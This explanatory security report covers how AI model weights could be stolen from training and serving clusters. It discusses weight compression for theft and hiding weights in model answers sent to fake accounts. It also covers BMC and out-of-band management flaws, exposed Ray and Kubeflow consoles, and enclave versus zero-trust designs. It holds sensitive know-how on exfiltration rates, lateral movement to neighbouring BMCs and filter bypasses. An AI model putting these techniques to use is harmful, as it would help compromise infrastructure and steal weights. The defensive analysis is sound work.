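In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's weights can be compressed for theft. A thief needs only a small file and can spend time and computing power restoring it after the theft, whereas companies that compress models for everyday use need the result to run efficiently right away.

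The method divides each layer's weights into small groups of numbers and finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. For each original group, the file stores only a reference to the closest codebook entry. The method repeats this compression on the remaining errors up to four times and adds scaling factors. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the codebooks and trains the model on ordinary text until it works again.

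The best result was for Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, making it about 14 times smaller, then retrained it on one billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. Randomly initialized weights given the same retraining scored 25.6 percent, about the same as guessing, so the model's ability came from the compressed weights.

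A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, and even at 3 bits it lost 5 points. It also got only a twentieth as much retraining, so the experiment can't show whether the larger model was harder to compress or just needed more retraining. The most alarming figure, a 160-fold reduction for Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, is an estimate based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, without a full evaluation of whether the restored model could still answer questions.

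A factor of 14 is therefore the best-supported estimate. It comes from a model far smaller than those an attacker would want to steal from the example facility, but it is close to the tenfold reduction that RAND advises defenders to assume. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model shrinks to 144 GB, which takes 13 days to transfer at one megabit per second instead of 185. Under a ceiling of 20 GB per year, the transfer would take about seven years. If the 160-fold figure were right, the file would be 12.5 GB and the transfer would take less than eight months under the same ceiling.

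### Hiding weights in a model's answers

Brown and colleagues also modeled a theft from a serving site. Their attacker has taken over the servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original, E is the output each account receives per day in bits, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each output that can hide data. For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, they assumed up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of up to 10 percent.

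With those upper values and ten pages of text per account per day, the theft takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with the assumed 32-fold compression. With one image per account per day, it takes 118 days without compression and less than four days with it. At 14-fold compression, the image case would take about eight and a half days. The rate of legitimate output therefore matters at least as much as the compression.

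Brown and colleagues also assume that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day. Under that assumption, compression raises the chance of success with text alone from 0.25 percent to 83 percent. This part of the model is the least reliable, because the chance of detection stays the same however fast the attacker works, and the model leaves out the computing power that compression would use on the hijacked servers, which a defender might notice.

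They tried several defenses. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. A forensic watermark was more promising. This is a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, though the experiments didn't include deliberate attempts to remove it. The example company could give each serving site a differently marked copy. If a stolen model turned up, the mark might reveal which conduit had failed.

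### When a cap can't work

A cap on outbound data works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it doesn't hold. It may already not hold for large public services. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text generate 3 TB per day, which is more than the size of the example model. If each user also receives an image, the total is around 150 TB per day. Splitting the service among many sites lowers the traffic at each one, but every site then holds a complete copy of the weights, and an attacker inside several sites can take a different part from each.

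Operators can still narrow some of the connections. Brown and colleagues suggest placing image and voice generation on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text. The example company also benefits from separating its training cluster from its serving sites. Researchers' results are small, so the training cluster can have a strict cap on outbound data even if the serving sites can't.

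A bandwidth cap is harder to apply when training spans several sites. The sites must regularly exchange model updates, and a full update for the example model is also 2 TB. Even one exchange per day requires an average of 185 megabits per second, and a thief with that bandwidth could copy the whole model daily. The SL5 draft confines each enclave to one facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. They give one example of a workaround, carrying updates between sites on physical media once a day, and call it speculative.

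A cap also has to cover every cable leaving the cluster, including those that nobody uses for data. Even the slow out-of-band management network could carry the example model's weights out in 4.4 hours.

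## Out-of-band management of servers, switches and power equipment

An intruder on the out-of-band network can restart a server from a different disk, so the operating system that normally enforces file permissions never starts. This is a more serious risk than copying files. Administrators need the same ability when a server has crashed, so a company can restrict it but not remove it.

### What a BMC can do

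A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory and storage, and usually its own copy of Linux. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the server does. One login provides access to the server's screen and keyboard, power switch, firmware updates, text console and virtual media, according to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a conference presentation on flaws in these controllers.

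Virtual media presents a disk image to the server as if it were a USB drive. An administrator in another building can use it to reinstall a broken server. An attacker can use it to boot a compute server from their own image and become root without defeating any protection in the server's usual operating system. The server is still connected to the storage network, so the attacker can typically read any user's files there.

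A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate computer, so security software on the server can't observe it. Some BMCs can read the server's memory while it runs. In 2019, researchers used an HPE controller to recover the NotPetya malware's encryption keys from a server the malware had locked. Moore found memory access easy on older HPE controllers and harder on others, where the server's own memory protection can block it.

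A BMC is also a good place to hide malware, because reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks doesn't change the controller's storage. The malware iLOBleed, which researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, simulated firmware upgrades while remaining installed.

### IPMI and Redfish

Administrators control BMCs mainly through two protocols. The older one, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), has a design flaw that Dan Farmer published in 2013. During login, the BMC sends the caller a value computed from the account's password before the caller has proved that they know the password. An attacker who names a valid account can test guesses against this value on their own hardware, without causing any failed logins. The specification requires this exchange, so a firmware update can't remove the flaw without violating the standard.

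IPMI requires the BMC to store passwords in recoverable form, because the BMC needs the original password to check a login. An attacker who reads one BMC's storage can therefore recover its passwords and, if the company uses the same password everywhere, log in to every other BMC.

Redfish, the newer protocol, uses ordinary web requests over encrypted connections. Moore advises operators to turn IPMI off where they can and use only Redfish, which avoids most of the weak points. But Redfish software has also had serious flaws.

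The best-known flaw is CVE-2024-54085, in the MegaRAC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed it in March 2025. Redfish has an interface for requests from the BMC's own server. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that the faulty firmware used a label written by the sender to determine where a request came from, so an outsider could forge it and get full administrative access without a password. AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* still counted 4,110 devices on the internet that appeared to run MegaRAC, though some may already have been updated.

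On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. Federal agencies had until July 16 to fix the flaw or stop using the product. The listing is evidence of attacks using the flaw, but not of attacks on AI clusters in particular.

### Flaws and exposure since 2025

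In September 2025, Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reported two more flaws in Supermicro controllers, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. The security company Binarly, which found them, said AI data centers were among the places at risk.

Moore's 2026 research produced 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws in three vendors' software give an attacker administrative access without one. The research also covered OpenBMC, open-source firmware that NVIDIA and several server makers build on. Moore used language models for much of the analysis, which took about a month, and attackers could presumably do the same.

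Estimates of how many controllers are on the public internet vary. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reported a July count by researchers at Lava. Moore's scan found about 82,000 BMCs, and compared all the out-of-band devices it found with a sample from companies' internal networks:

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
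| Open to attack without a password, older flaws only | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Open to attack without a password, new flaws included | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Sent a password-derived value before login | 18.6% | 47.4% |

More than a fifth of the internet addresses appeared to be decoys, which the scan counted but didn't test. Without them, the new figure for the internet would also be about 29 percent. The internal sample comes from customers of runZero, a company that Moore co-founded, so it may not represent AI companies. The internal column is still more relevant here, because an attacker who controls an employee's laptop is already inside the network.

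### NVIDIA's separation of the networks

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of an April 2026 design for clusters of its Rubin GPUs, puts training traffic on separate InfiniBand switches and the other three networks on Ethernet. A technique called VXLAN wraps each network's traffic in its own label so that the three networks can share equipment without their traffic mixing. The out-of-band network also has its own switches in the racks and a dedicated uplink for disaster recovery.

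NVIDIA's descriptions of how separate this network is differ. NVIDIA calls it "physically and logically isolated", but also describes VXLANs that carry it over the common Ethernet fabric and states that logical separation secures its ports. The older design for GB200 servers also relies on logical separation, although it connects devices that "should be physically isolated from system users". The example company should trace the cables to find out which switches the networks share.

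The out-of-band network reaches much more than servers:

| Equipment | Normal use | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Switch consoles | Configure switches and repair faulty settings | Remove the barriers between zones |
| Data processing units | Handle networking and storage for a server | Change which networks the server can reach |
| Power distribution units and power shelves | Supply and measure power in the racks | Shut down racks |
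| Uninterruptible power supplies | Keep equipment running when the mains fail | Cut the backup power or damage equipment |
| Cooling controls | Regulate temperature and coolant flow | Force a shutdown through overheating |

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors. In the Rubin design, NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU separates storage traffic from in-band traffic at each server. That separation can hold even against an attacker with root on the server, provided the server can't reconfigure the card. But the card has its own BMC on the out-of-band network. In the GB200 design, that network also carries the management traffic for InfiniBand and NVLink. An attacker who controls the out-of-band zone may therefore be able to remove the boundaries between all the other zones.

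Operators also have many devices to protect. At 9,216 GPUs, the GB200 design has 128 racks, each with 18 servers, nine NVLink switches and eight power shelves. Each server has three BMCs, one for the server itself and two on its DPUs. Counting one controller for each switch and power shelf, the total is about 9,000, excluding storage and Ethernet switches.

### Power and cooling

Attacks on power and cooling are mainly a sabotage risk. An attacker who shuts down the racks can stop a training run and perhaps damage the hardware, but controlling a pump does not give access to checkpoints.

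In March 2022, the security company Armis disclosed three flaws, called TLStorm, in Smart-UPS power supplies from APC, a Schneider Electric brand. Two were in the encrypted connection between the device and the manufacturer's cloud service, and an attacker could exploit them over the internet. The third was that the devices accepted firmware without a valid signature. Armis showed that an attacker could switch off the power or physically damage the device.

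TLStorm illustrates a risk of vendor support in general. A power supply that reports to its manufacturer, or a support engineer's permanent remote connection, keeps a path open between the out-of-band zone and a network that the company doesn't control. The example company could instead open such connections only for scheduled repairs, limit them to the equipment under repair, and record each session.

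One building block of the GB200 design needs 1.2 megawatts of power and uses liquid cooling, so NVIDIA expects customers to connect the cluster to the building management system, which controls the data center's physical plant. The example facility's flow table has no row for the building management system. That system should be a seventh zone, from which the management zone can read temperatures and coolant flow. If the cluster's software must also shut a valve after a leak, the company can permit that one command.

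### How the separation fails

Some BMCs have no network port of their own and share the server's, so they are behind firewall rules meant for the server. The board's designer decides whether the port is shared, but an administrator can change this later with a command. Sharing can also happen by accident. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that after a configuration reset, a BMC on a shared port can obtain an address on whatever network the cable leads to. NVIDIA's GPU servers have dedicated BMC ports, so the example company should look first at its other machines, such as login servers and the old office file server.

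Factory passwords are another weak point. Moore found 694 HPE servers at 84 organizations still using the password printed on their factory label. Each password was unique to its server, but many were only eight digits long, so a single GPU could crack them in seconds using the password hash that IPMI reveals. Other HPE servers have factory passwords that mix letters and digits. Moore never completed a search for these, so more servers, including newer models, may still be using their factory passwords.

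The management server bridges the in-band and out-of-band networks by design, because it configures servers over the first and restarts them over the second. NVIDIA's cluster management software connects to both. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, a service that installs operating systems on physical servers. The flaw let a user with permission to deploy a server send raw commands to its BMC, which Ironic was supposed to allow only system administrators to do. The firewall would have let the commands through, because they came from Ironic itself, whose traffic was permitted.

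### From one compute server to its neighbor's BMC

Premise 2 of the argument for zoning is that every path from the corporate zone to a protected zone is a known conduit. In the example facility, only the management zone may open connections to the out-of-band zone. The attacker could use the researcher's account to run a job, then exploit an operating system flaw to become root on a compute server. The firewall would block direct connections from that server to any BMC, but the server could still reach its own BMC through the circuit board.

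On many servers, this internal channel requires no BMC login. Moore found that a user with root access to the server can use it to add a BMC account, set a password or replace the firmware. An attacker who does this controls a small computer already connected to the out-of-band network. If all the BMCs share one flat network, the attacker can contact a neighboring server's BMC directly and take it over using a shared password or an unpatched flaw.

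A compromised compute server can reach its neighbor's BMC if the internal channel is open and the management network is flat. Premise 2 fails in that case, because this path isn't in the flow table. The path also avoids the gateway where the company checks its administrators' logins. runZero warns that the new BMC flaws may let attackers bypass network segmentation. The evidence for the whole route is indirect, because Moore confirmed attacks on nine physical servers from two vendors, not on a large GPU cluster.

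The company can break the path by disabling the internal channel, which Moore reports some companies that rent out whole servers already do. It can also give each BMC a unique password and, as Moore recommends, a separate VLAN. Separating the BMCs matters most because it still helps when the firmware has an unknown flaw. A network can have only 4,094 standard VLANs, too few for 9,000 BMCs. Many switches can instead isolate individual ports, so that each BMC can exchange traffic only with the management servers.

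Those servers then become the main remaining risk. They regularly poll every BMC for its status, and a compromised BMC could send a reply that exploits a flaw in their software.

### What CISA and the NSA advise

In June 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published joint guidance advising operators to replace default BMC credentials, put BMCs on an isolated VLAN, update their firmware regularly and monitor it for unexpected changes. CISA (2023) observed that operators often overlook these measures. Moore's measurements three years later suggest that many still do.

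Putting all BMCs on a single isolated VLAN protects them from laptops but not from each other. This setup was a reasonable minimum for an ordinary server room. In a training cluster, where researchers run their own code on thousands of servers, port isolation between BMCs is worth the extra work.

CISA also issued Binding Operational Directive 23-02 that month. It gives federal civilian agencies 14 days to take an exposed management interface off the internet or put it behind a separate access control point. The directive covers BMCs and the management interfaces of switches, routers and firewalls. It doesn't bind private AI companies, and a company that followed it fully could still have a flat internal management network.

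### Access during an outage

An out-of-band network that nobody can reach from outside is more secure, but it can slow recovery when something breaks. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centers, and the out-of-band network failed too. Engineers had to travel to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook still considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

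An AI company can probably accept the same trade-off for its training cluster. An outage leaves expensive GPUs idle, but the job can resume from its last checkpoint, and customers are unaffected if the serving sites are separate. If trained staff are always on site, the company could do without remote access to the out-of-band network.

Otherwise, it needs one entrance that works when everything else is down. This could be a hardened gateway with its own internet connection from a second provider, which on-site staff switch on only during an emergency. NVIDIA's dedicated uplink could serve this purpose if the customer's router accepts connections only from the gateway. The gateway also needs a few emergency accounts of its own, because the usual login service may also be down. The company should test the procedure with the main network switched off to reveal any hidden dependence on it.

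## Orchestration control planes and consoles exposed to the internet

The orchestration control plane, made up of the schedulers and their APIs, runs the code people send it, so anyone whose requests it accepts can use the GPUs. An attacker can therefore run code on a cluster without taking over a BMC.

The control plane works one layer above hardware management and assigns jobs, such as training runs or evaluations, to servers that are already running. A job needs data and GPUs, but many clusters also let it start other jobs or change their permissions, which it rarely needs to do.

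### Why access means running code

People use the control plane through commands, programming interfaces or web pages called consoles. Access to any of six common tools lets an attacker run code, or comes close to it:

| Tool | Normal use | What an attacker with access can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm | Queues jobs and assigns servers to them | Run any program under a user's name |
| Kubernetes | Starts and supervises containers (packaged programs) | Start containers and, with enough permissions, read stored passwords |
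| Ray | Spreads a Python program over many machines | Run any code on every machine in the Ray cluster |
| Kubeflow | Manages machine-learning work on Kubernetes | Start notebooks and pipelines that contain any program |
| Jupyter | Runs code that a user types into a browser page, called a notebook | Run code with the notebook server's permissions |
| MLflow | Records experiments and stores the resulting models | Copy models, or replace one with a malicious file |

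Slurm comes from supercomputing, where many people share a machine, and it runs each job under the account of the user who submitted it. Its usual authentication system, MUNGE, uses a secret key stored on every server in the cluster. An attacker with root on one server can copy the key and send requests as any user. Kubernetes also authenticates requests, but it gives programs their own identities, called service accounts, which often have more permissions than they need.

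Ray has much weaker internal boundaries. *Security*, the project's own guidance, warns that anyone who can connect to the dashboard or the job interface can run arbitrary code. Ray doesn't isolate jobs in the same cluster from each other or limit what individual developers may do there, so teams that need isolation must run separate clusters.

MLflow is a less direct route because it doesn't schedule jobs. But many Python programs save models in the pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. An attacker who replaces a stored model only has to wait for a researcher's job to load it.

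Many of these tools began as software for one person or a small team. Jupyter's developers designed it for a single user on a local machine, according to *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), but many organizations now run notebook servers on corporate networks and in the cloud, partly to give staff access to a cluster. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a broader pattern in which developers of software that serves AI models assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one.

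### Tesla and the Kubeflow mining campaigns

The argument for zoning assumes that the attacker starts in the corporate zone. That assumption fails when a console is exposed to the internet, because the attacker can then start in the management or compute zone without first compromising a laptop.

In January 2018, the security company RedLock found a Tesla Kubernetes console exposed to the internet without a password. Trend Micro's *Tesla and Jenkins Servers Fall Victim to Cryptominers* quotes RedLock's finding that one pod, a small group of containers, held credentials for Tesla's Amazon cloud account. The credentials gave access to stored data, including vehicle telemetry. *Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2018) reported that intruders were already using the account to mine cryptocurrency. They seemed to keep processor use low on purpose and hid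 their addresses behind Cloudflare's network. Tesla fixed the problem in about two business days and said the impact seemed limited to its own test cars. RedLock couldn't tell how long the intruders had had access.

In April 2020, Microsoft saw the same cryptocurrency-mining container image on tens of Kubernetes clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow. By default, Kubeflow's dashboard is accessible only from inside the cluster, and users are supposed to reach it through a tunnel. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) explains that some users had instead put it behind a public load balancer, probably for convenience. Anyone who found the dashboard could start a notebook server from any image, even one that wasn't a notebook. They could also run code in a real notebook, whose service account could deploy more containers by default.

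Microsoft recommended allowing only trusted images, but attackers got around this a year later. In May 2021, they started mining on many clusters at once, which suggests that they had scanned for targets in advance. Weizman (2021), in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*, found that they had used official images of TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning framework, and changed only the command that the containers ran. The images themselves would not have looked unusual on a machine-learning cluster.

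### ShadowRay and the dispute over its flaw

In March 2024, the security company Oligo disclosed a campaign against Ray clusters. The attackers exploited CVE-2023-48022. Ray's job interface had no login, so anyone who could reach it could run a command with one web request.

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, didn't consider this a vulnerability. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run arbitrary code, so the design lets anyone who can reach the dashboard do so. The security boundary is therefore outside the cluster, and operators must keep untrusted machines from connecting. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect to isolate their clusters.

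Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* objects that many users didn't know they had to provide this isolation. Common deployment templates made the dashboard accept connections on every network interface, and the industry experts Oligo consulted had never heard of the job interface. Many security scanners ignored the flaw because the public vulnerability catalog listed it as disputed.

Anyscale is right that a login wouldn't make Ray safe for people who don't trust each other, since their jobs would still share a cluster. But its argument depends on a network boundary that never fails. If a configuration error exposed the cluster, a login would mean that an outsider still needed a credential to get in. Anyscale partly accepted this and promised in the same post to add a login as an extra layer, but took almost two years to do so.

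The earliest sign of an attack dates from September 5, 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. Job histories showed that attackers had copied password hashes and opened remote shells. The compromised machines also held database passwords, private login keys and tokens for services such as Slack and OpenAI. Some tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, would have let an attacker overwrite a company's models. Oligo also found Ray's Kubernetes management software running with administrator permissions, which could let an attack on Ray spread to the whole Kubernetes cluster.

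### How the second campaign spread

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new group exploiting the same flaw in November 2025. The group's code got a list of all working machines in the cluster from Ray, then submitted a job to each one. This lateral movement required no stolen passwords or further exploits because Ray is built to run jobs across the cluster. A firewall between zones wouldn't have detected anything unusual.

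The attackers limited themselves to about 60 percent of the processors to avoid attention, and they hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. When a job failed, they read the error message in the dashboard and corrected their code, which a language model had probably written. Infected machines downloaded updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, and by November 10 they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

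One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers stole credentials that gave them full control of a production database. A network folder on one server held a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't establish that anyone copied the archive, but copying it at one gigabit per second would have taken about half an hour. The attackers seem to have mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but a thief looking for weights would have had the same access.

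In the example facility, compute servers can't connect to the internet, so the remote shells, updates and mining would all have failed. An exposed console would still be dangerous, because an attacker could submit a job that prints a password or part of a file, then read the output in the dashboard. The limit on outgoing data has to cover this path too.

### Attacks on consoles in 2026

On August 17, 2026, CISA added another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers can exploit it even when the console isn't exposed to the internet. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) explains that a malicious website or advertisement can use a developer's browser to reach Ray on the same computer or an internal network. The technique, called DNS rebinding, points the site's name first to the attacker's server and then to Ray's internal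 address, so the browser treats both as the same site and lets the page send requests to Ray.

To block browsers, Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent, a label identifying the sender's software, began with "Mozilla". But a web page can change this label in Firefox and Safari, according to *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw.

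A botnet called RondoDox adopted the attack within days of its disclosure, but apparently made a mistake. GajShield's *CISA adds one known exploited vulnerability to catalog* reports that the botnet's requests carried the label that Ray rejects. CISA's listing implies that other attacks worked, but the number of affected clusters is unknown.

The example facility's firewall stops a web page on a laptop from reaching Ray directly. But a researcher can forward the console's port through a login session, so that it appears at a local address on the laptop. The laptop's browser can then reach Ray, and so can a malicious page open in it. The tunnel bridges the two zones, and the firewall allows it because it appears as a permitted login.

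Attackers can sometimes get around a login. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to AI models. The flaw can be exploited without logging in and could expose a company's keys for several model providers. Four flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, are also in CISA's catalog. A console therefore needs both a login and a network rule that keeps outsiders from reaching the login page.

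### How many consoles are exposed

Counts of exposed AI tools vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. After the first ShadowRay report, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards, while Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers. These figures may be compatible, since Oligo also mentioned hundreds of clusters, and one dashboard can control many machines.

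The later figures are harder to reconcile. Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan, a search engine for internet devices, to count more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers in November 2025. Their count included honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) reports only about 183,000 internet addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools a month earlier, rising to 294,000 by July 2026. If Ray was one of the 43 tools, the two methods must be counting different things.

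Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Ollama in the Wild* how much the count of exposed addresses depends on the counting period. They scanned the internet daily for a year for Ollama, a program that runs language models. Ollama isn't a control plane, but it also has no built-in login. They found 152,137 addresses over the year but only 16,059 on the last day, and about a quarter of all the addresses appeared on just one day.

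Other researchers search for hostnames instead of scanning every address. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr used public certificate records to find hosts with names like "ai" or "llm".

| Count | Method | Result | What it misses or mixes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys, March 2024 | Internet scan for Ray dashboards | 315 hosts | Machines behind each dashboard |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025 | Shodan data on Ray | Over 230,000 servers | Includes honeypots |
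| Xu and colleagues, February 2026 | Daily scan of Ollama's usual port | 16,059 addresses on the last day | Ollama on other ports |
| Censys, July 2026 | Internet scan for 43 tools | Over 294,000 addresses | Includes tools that may require a login |
| Marr, 2026 | Host names in certificate records | About 1 million services | Hosts with other names |

Services exposed to the internet may still restrict access. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covers 320,012 endpoints, many of which refused requests without a login. Marr sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers, and 31 percent answered.

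All these counts also leave out consoles accessible only from a company's internal network, the ones that matter most to an attacker on an employee's laptop.

Even a brief exposure is risky. Hammouchi and Lenzini report that scanners list new AI services within hours, and their honeypot caught a program designed to steal cloud credentials. In *OllamaDrama* (2026), four honeypots recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days, or about 870 per honeypot per day.

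### How a private console becomes public

A program can accept connections only from its own machine, by listening on 127.0.0.1, or through every network interface, by listening on 0.0.0.0. Ollama accepts only local connections when installed directly, but its official container image listens on all interfaces. Oligo found that Ray's Kubernetes deployment guide also encouraged setting the dashboard to 0.0.0.0. This setting leaves the firewall as the only barrier between a console and the internet.

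Cloud load balancers can remove that barrier. They give customer-facing services a public address, and changing one setting can do the same for an internal console, as in the Kubeflow attacks. Port forwarding on a router or server can also expose a console if it accepts connections from anywhere. Either change can solve a researcher's access problem in a minute, and the researcher may never notice the exposure because the console works as it did before.

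The company can take this decision away from individual researchers. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a platform that applies Ray's network advice to every Ray cluster by default. The example company could likewise block public load balancers everywhere except its serving sites.

### Where consoles belong

Consoles should accept connections only from the access zone, through a gateway that checks each person's identity and records what they submit. Ray's built-in login isn't enough for this because everyone in a cluster shares one token. Ray looks for the token in the user's home directory by default (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). If the example facility's home directories are on the old office file server, an attacker on that server could copy the token. Saglam describes the login as on by default, but Ray's *Token Authentication* lists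 the default as "disabled", so administrators should check the setting.

Jobs shouldn't be able to call the administrative interface. Kubernetes normally gives every container a service account's credentials, but administrators can turn this off for training jobs. Jobs that need to start other jobs, and automated build runners that submit work, should have accounts limited to that task.

The example facility's flow table must be corrected to let compute servers connect to the control plane in the management zone, because the Slurm or Kubernetes agent on each server has to report there. The firewall between the zones can't distinguish an agent's connection from a job's, since both come from the same server, so the server has to block the jobs' connections. An attacker with root on the server can remove that block and use the agent's credentials, so Kubernetes should restrict each agent to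 its own server's work. Slurm can't enforce such a restriction with MUNGE, because all the servers share one key.

Ray is harder to place because researchers often start it inside a job, which puts its console in the compute zone. Each project should have its own Ray cluster that other compute servers can't connect to. Administrators also have to know that Ray is in use, and Field Effect warns that it often doesn't appear in software inventories because teams install it as a Python package.

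*Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* describes a tool that Anyscale released after the 2024 attacks to check Ray clusters for accidental exposure. A test from the internet can't find a console that is open only to the corporate zone, so the example company should also try to connect from an ordinary employee laptop.

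## Sealed enclaves and zero-trust access compared

The gateway in front of the example company's consoles combines two security approaches that often compete. One keeps sensitive systems where an office laptop can't reach them. The other lets the laptop reach them but checks the user and the device on every request. Most companies do some of each, and the disagreement is over which should protect the most valuable systems.

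### What each model assumes

An enclave is an environment with a strong boundary that holds both the sensitive systems and the tools to work on them. In a sealed enclave, researchers write code, run jobs and read results on machines inside the boundary, and they use a different computer for email. No network route leads in from the corporate zone. An environment is therefore not sealed if researchers enter it by remote desktop from an office laptop, however strong its other controls are.

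Zero-trust access grants or denies each request based on the identity of the user and the device, and does not trust a request because of its network location. NIST defined the approach in 2020 in Special Publication 800-207. Haddock (2025), in *Challenges and Tradeoffs of Zero Trust Architecture in High Performance Computing*, summarizes the definition as a set of ideas for deciding each request accurately, with the fewest permissions necessary, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". In NIST's design, a policy engine makes each decision, and an enforcement point in front of the resource allows or blocks the request.

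Google built the best-known example of zero-trust access, BeyondCorp, after Operation Aurora, and its engineers described it in a series of papers that began in 2014. Google keeps an inventory of the devices it manages and gives each one a certificate, a digital credential that identifies it. When an employee opens an internal application, the request goes to an internet-facing proxy. The proxy has the employee sign in, checks the device's certificate and applies the same access rules whether the employee is in a Google building or a café. A laptop with outdated software may lose access to sensitive applications.

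A sealed enclave depends on the company knowing every way across the boundary and being able to control it. Zero-trust access is designed as if attackers are already on the network, but it depends on an identity system they haven't taken over.

### A laptop with a valid session

Suppose the attacker takes over the researcher's laptop while the researcher is signed in. If the company's zero-trust system ties sessions to device keys, a session token copied to another computer may be useless, because that computer lacks the laptop's private key. But an attacker who works through the laptop itself passes the check, since the user, the device and the key are all correct. The company may detect the malware and end the session, but until then the attacker can do whatever the researcher can.

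The attacker still can't explore the cluster as freely as on an open network, because the proxy forwards requests to particular applications and never connects the laptop to the network behind them.

In the enclave model, the stolen session gives the attacker access to email, chat and documents, but to nothing in the cluster. To steal data from the cluster, the attacker has to plant something that the company will bring inside, such as a software package or a dataset, and then find a way to get the data out.

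| What the attacker has | Zero-trust access | Sealed enclave |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen session token | Little, if sessions are tied to the device | No route to the enclave |
| Control of the laptop | Everything the researcher may do from it | Office systems only |
| Malicious code in a package | Runs wherever the researcher can run it | Must pass the import checks |
| Control of the company's identity system | Potentially any user's access | Nothing, if the enclave has its own accounts |
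| A foothold inside the cluster | Faces a new check at each system | Depends on the boundaries inside |

The bottom row is the enclave's main weakness. A strong outer wall does nothing to slow an attacker who is already past it.

### The SL5 draft's two boundaries

The fullest public design for an AI enclave is version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They designed it to defend against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't mean they endorse it.

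The design has an outer and an inner boundary. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to external networks and is used to develop, train and internally run models. The network can cover several sites, including an office in a city like San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

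The inner boundary surrounds the Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights. In the outer network, researchers can try out code that hasn't been through full human review, and AI models can write experiments and run them on confined machines. A Weight Enclave runs only tested and cryptographically signed code and bans interactive coding environments. A researcher who wants to debug a failed training run can't open a notebook in the enclave and would presumably have to submit a new version of the code for testing and signing.

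Outside data first goes to a physically separate staging area, where automated tools screen it for attacks such as poisoned training data and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers. An attacker who can't reach the network from a laptop might therefore still get something harmful into it.

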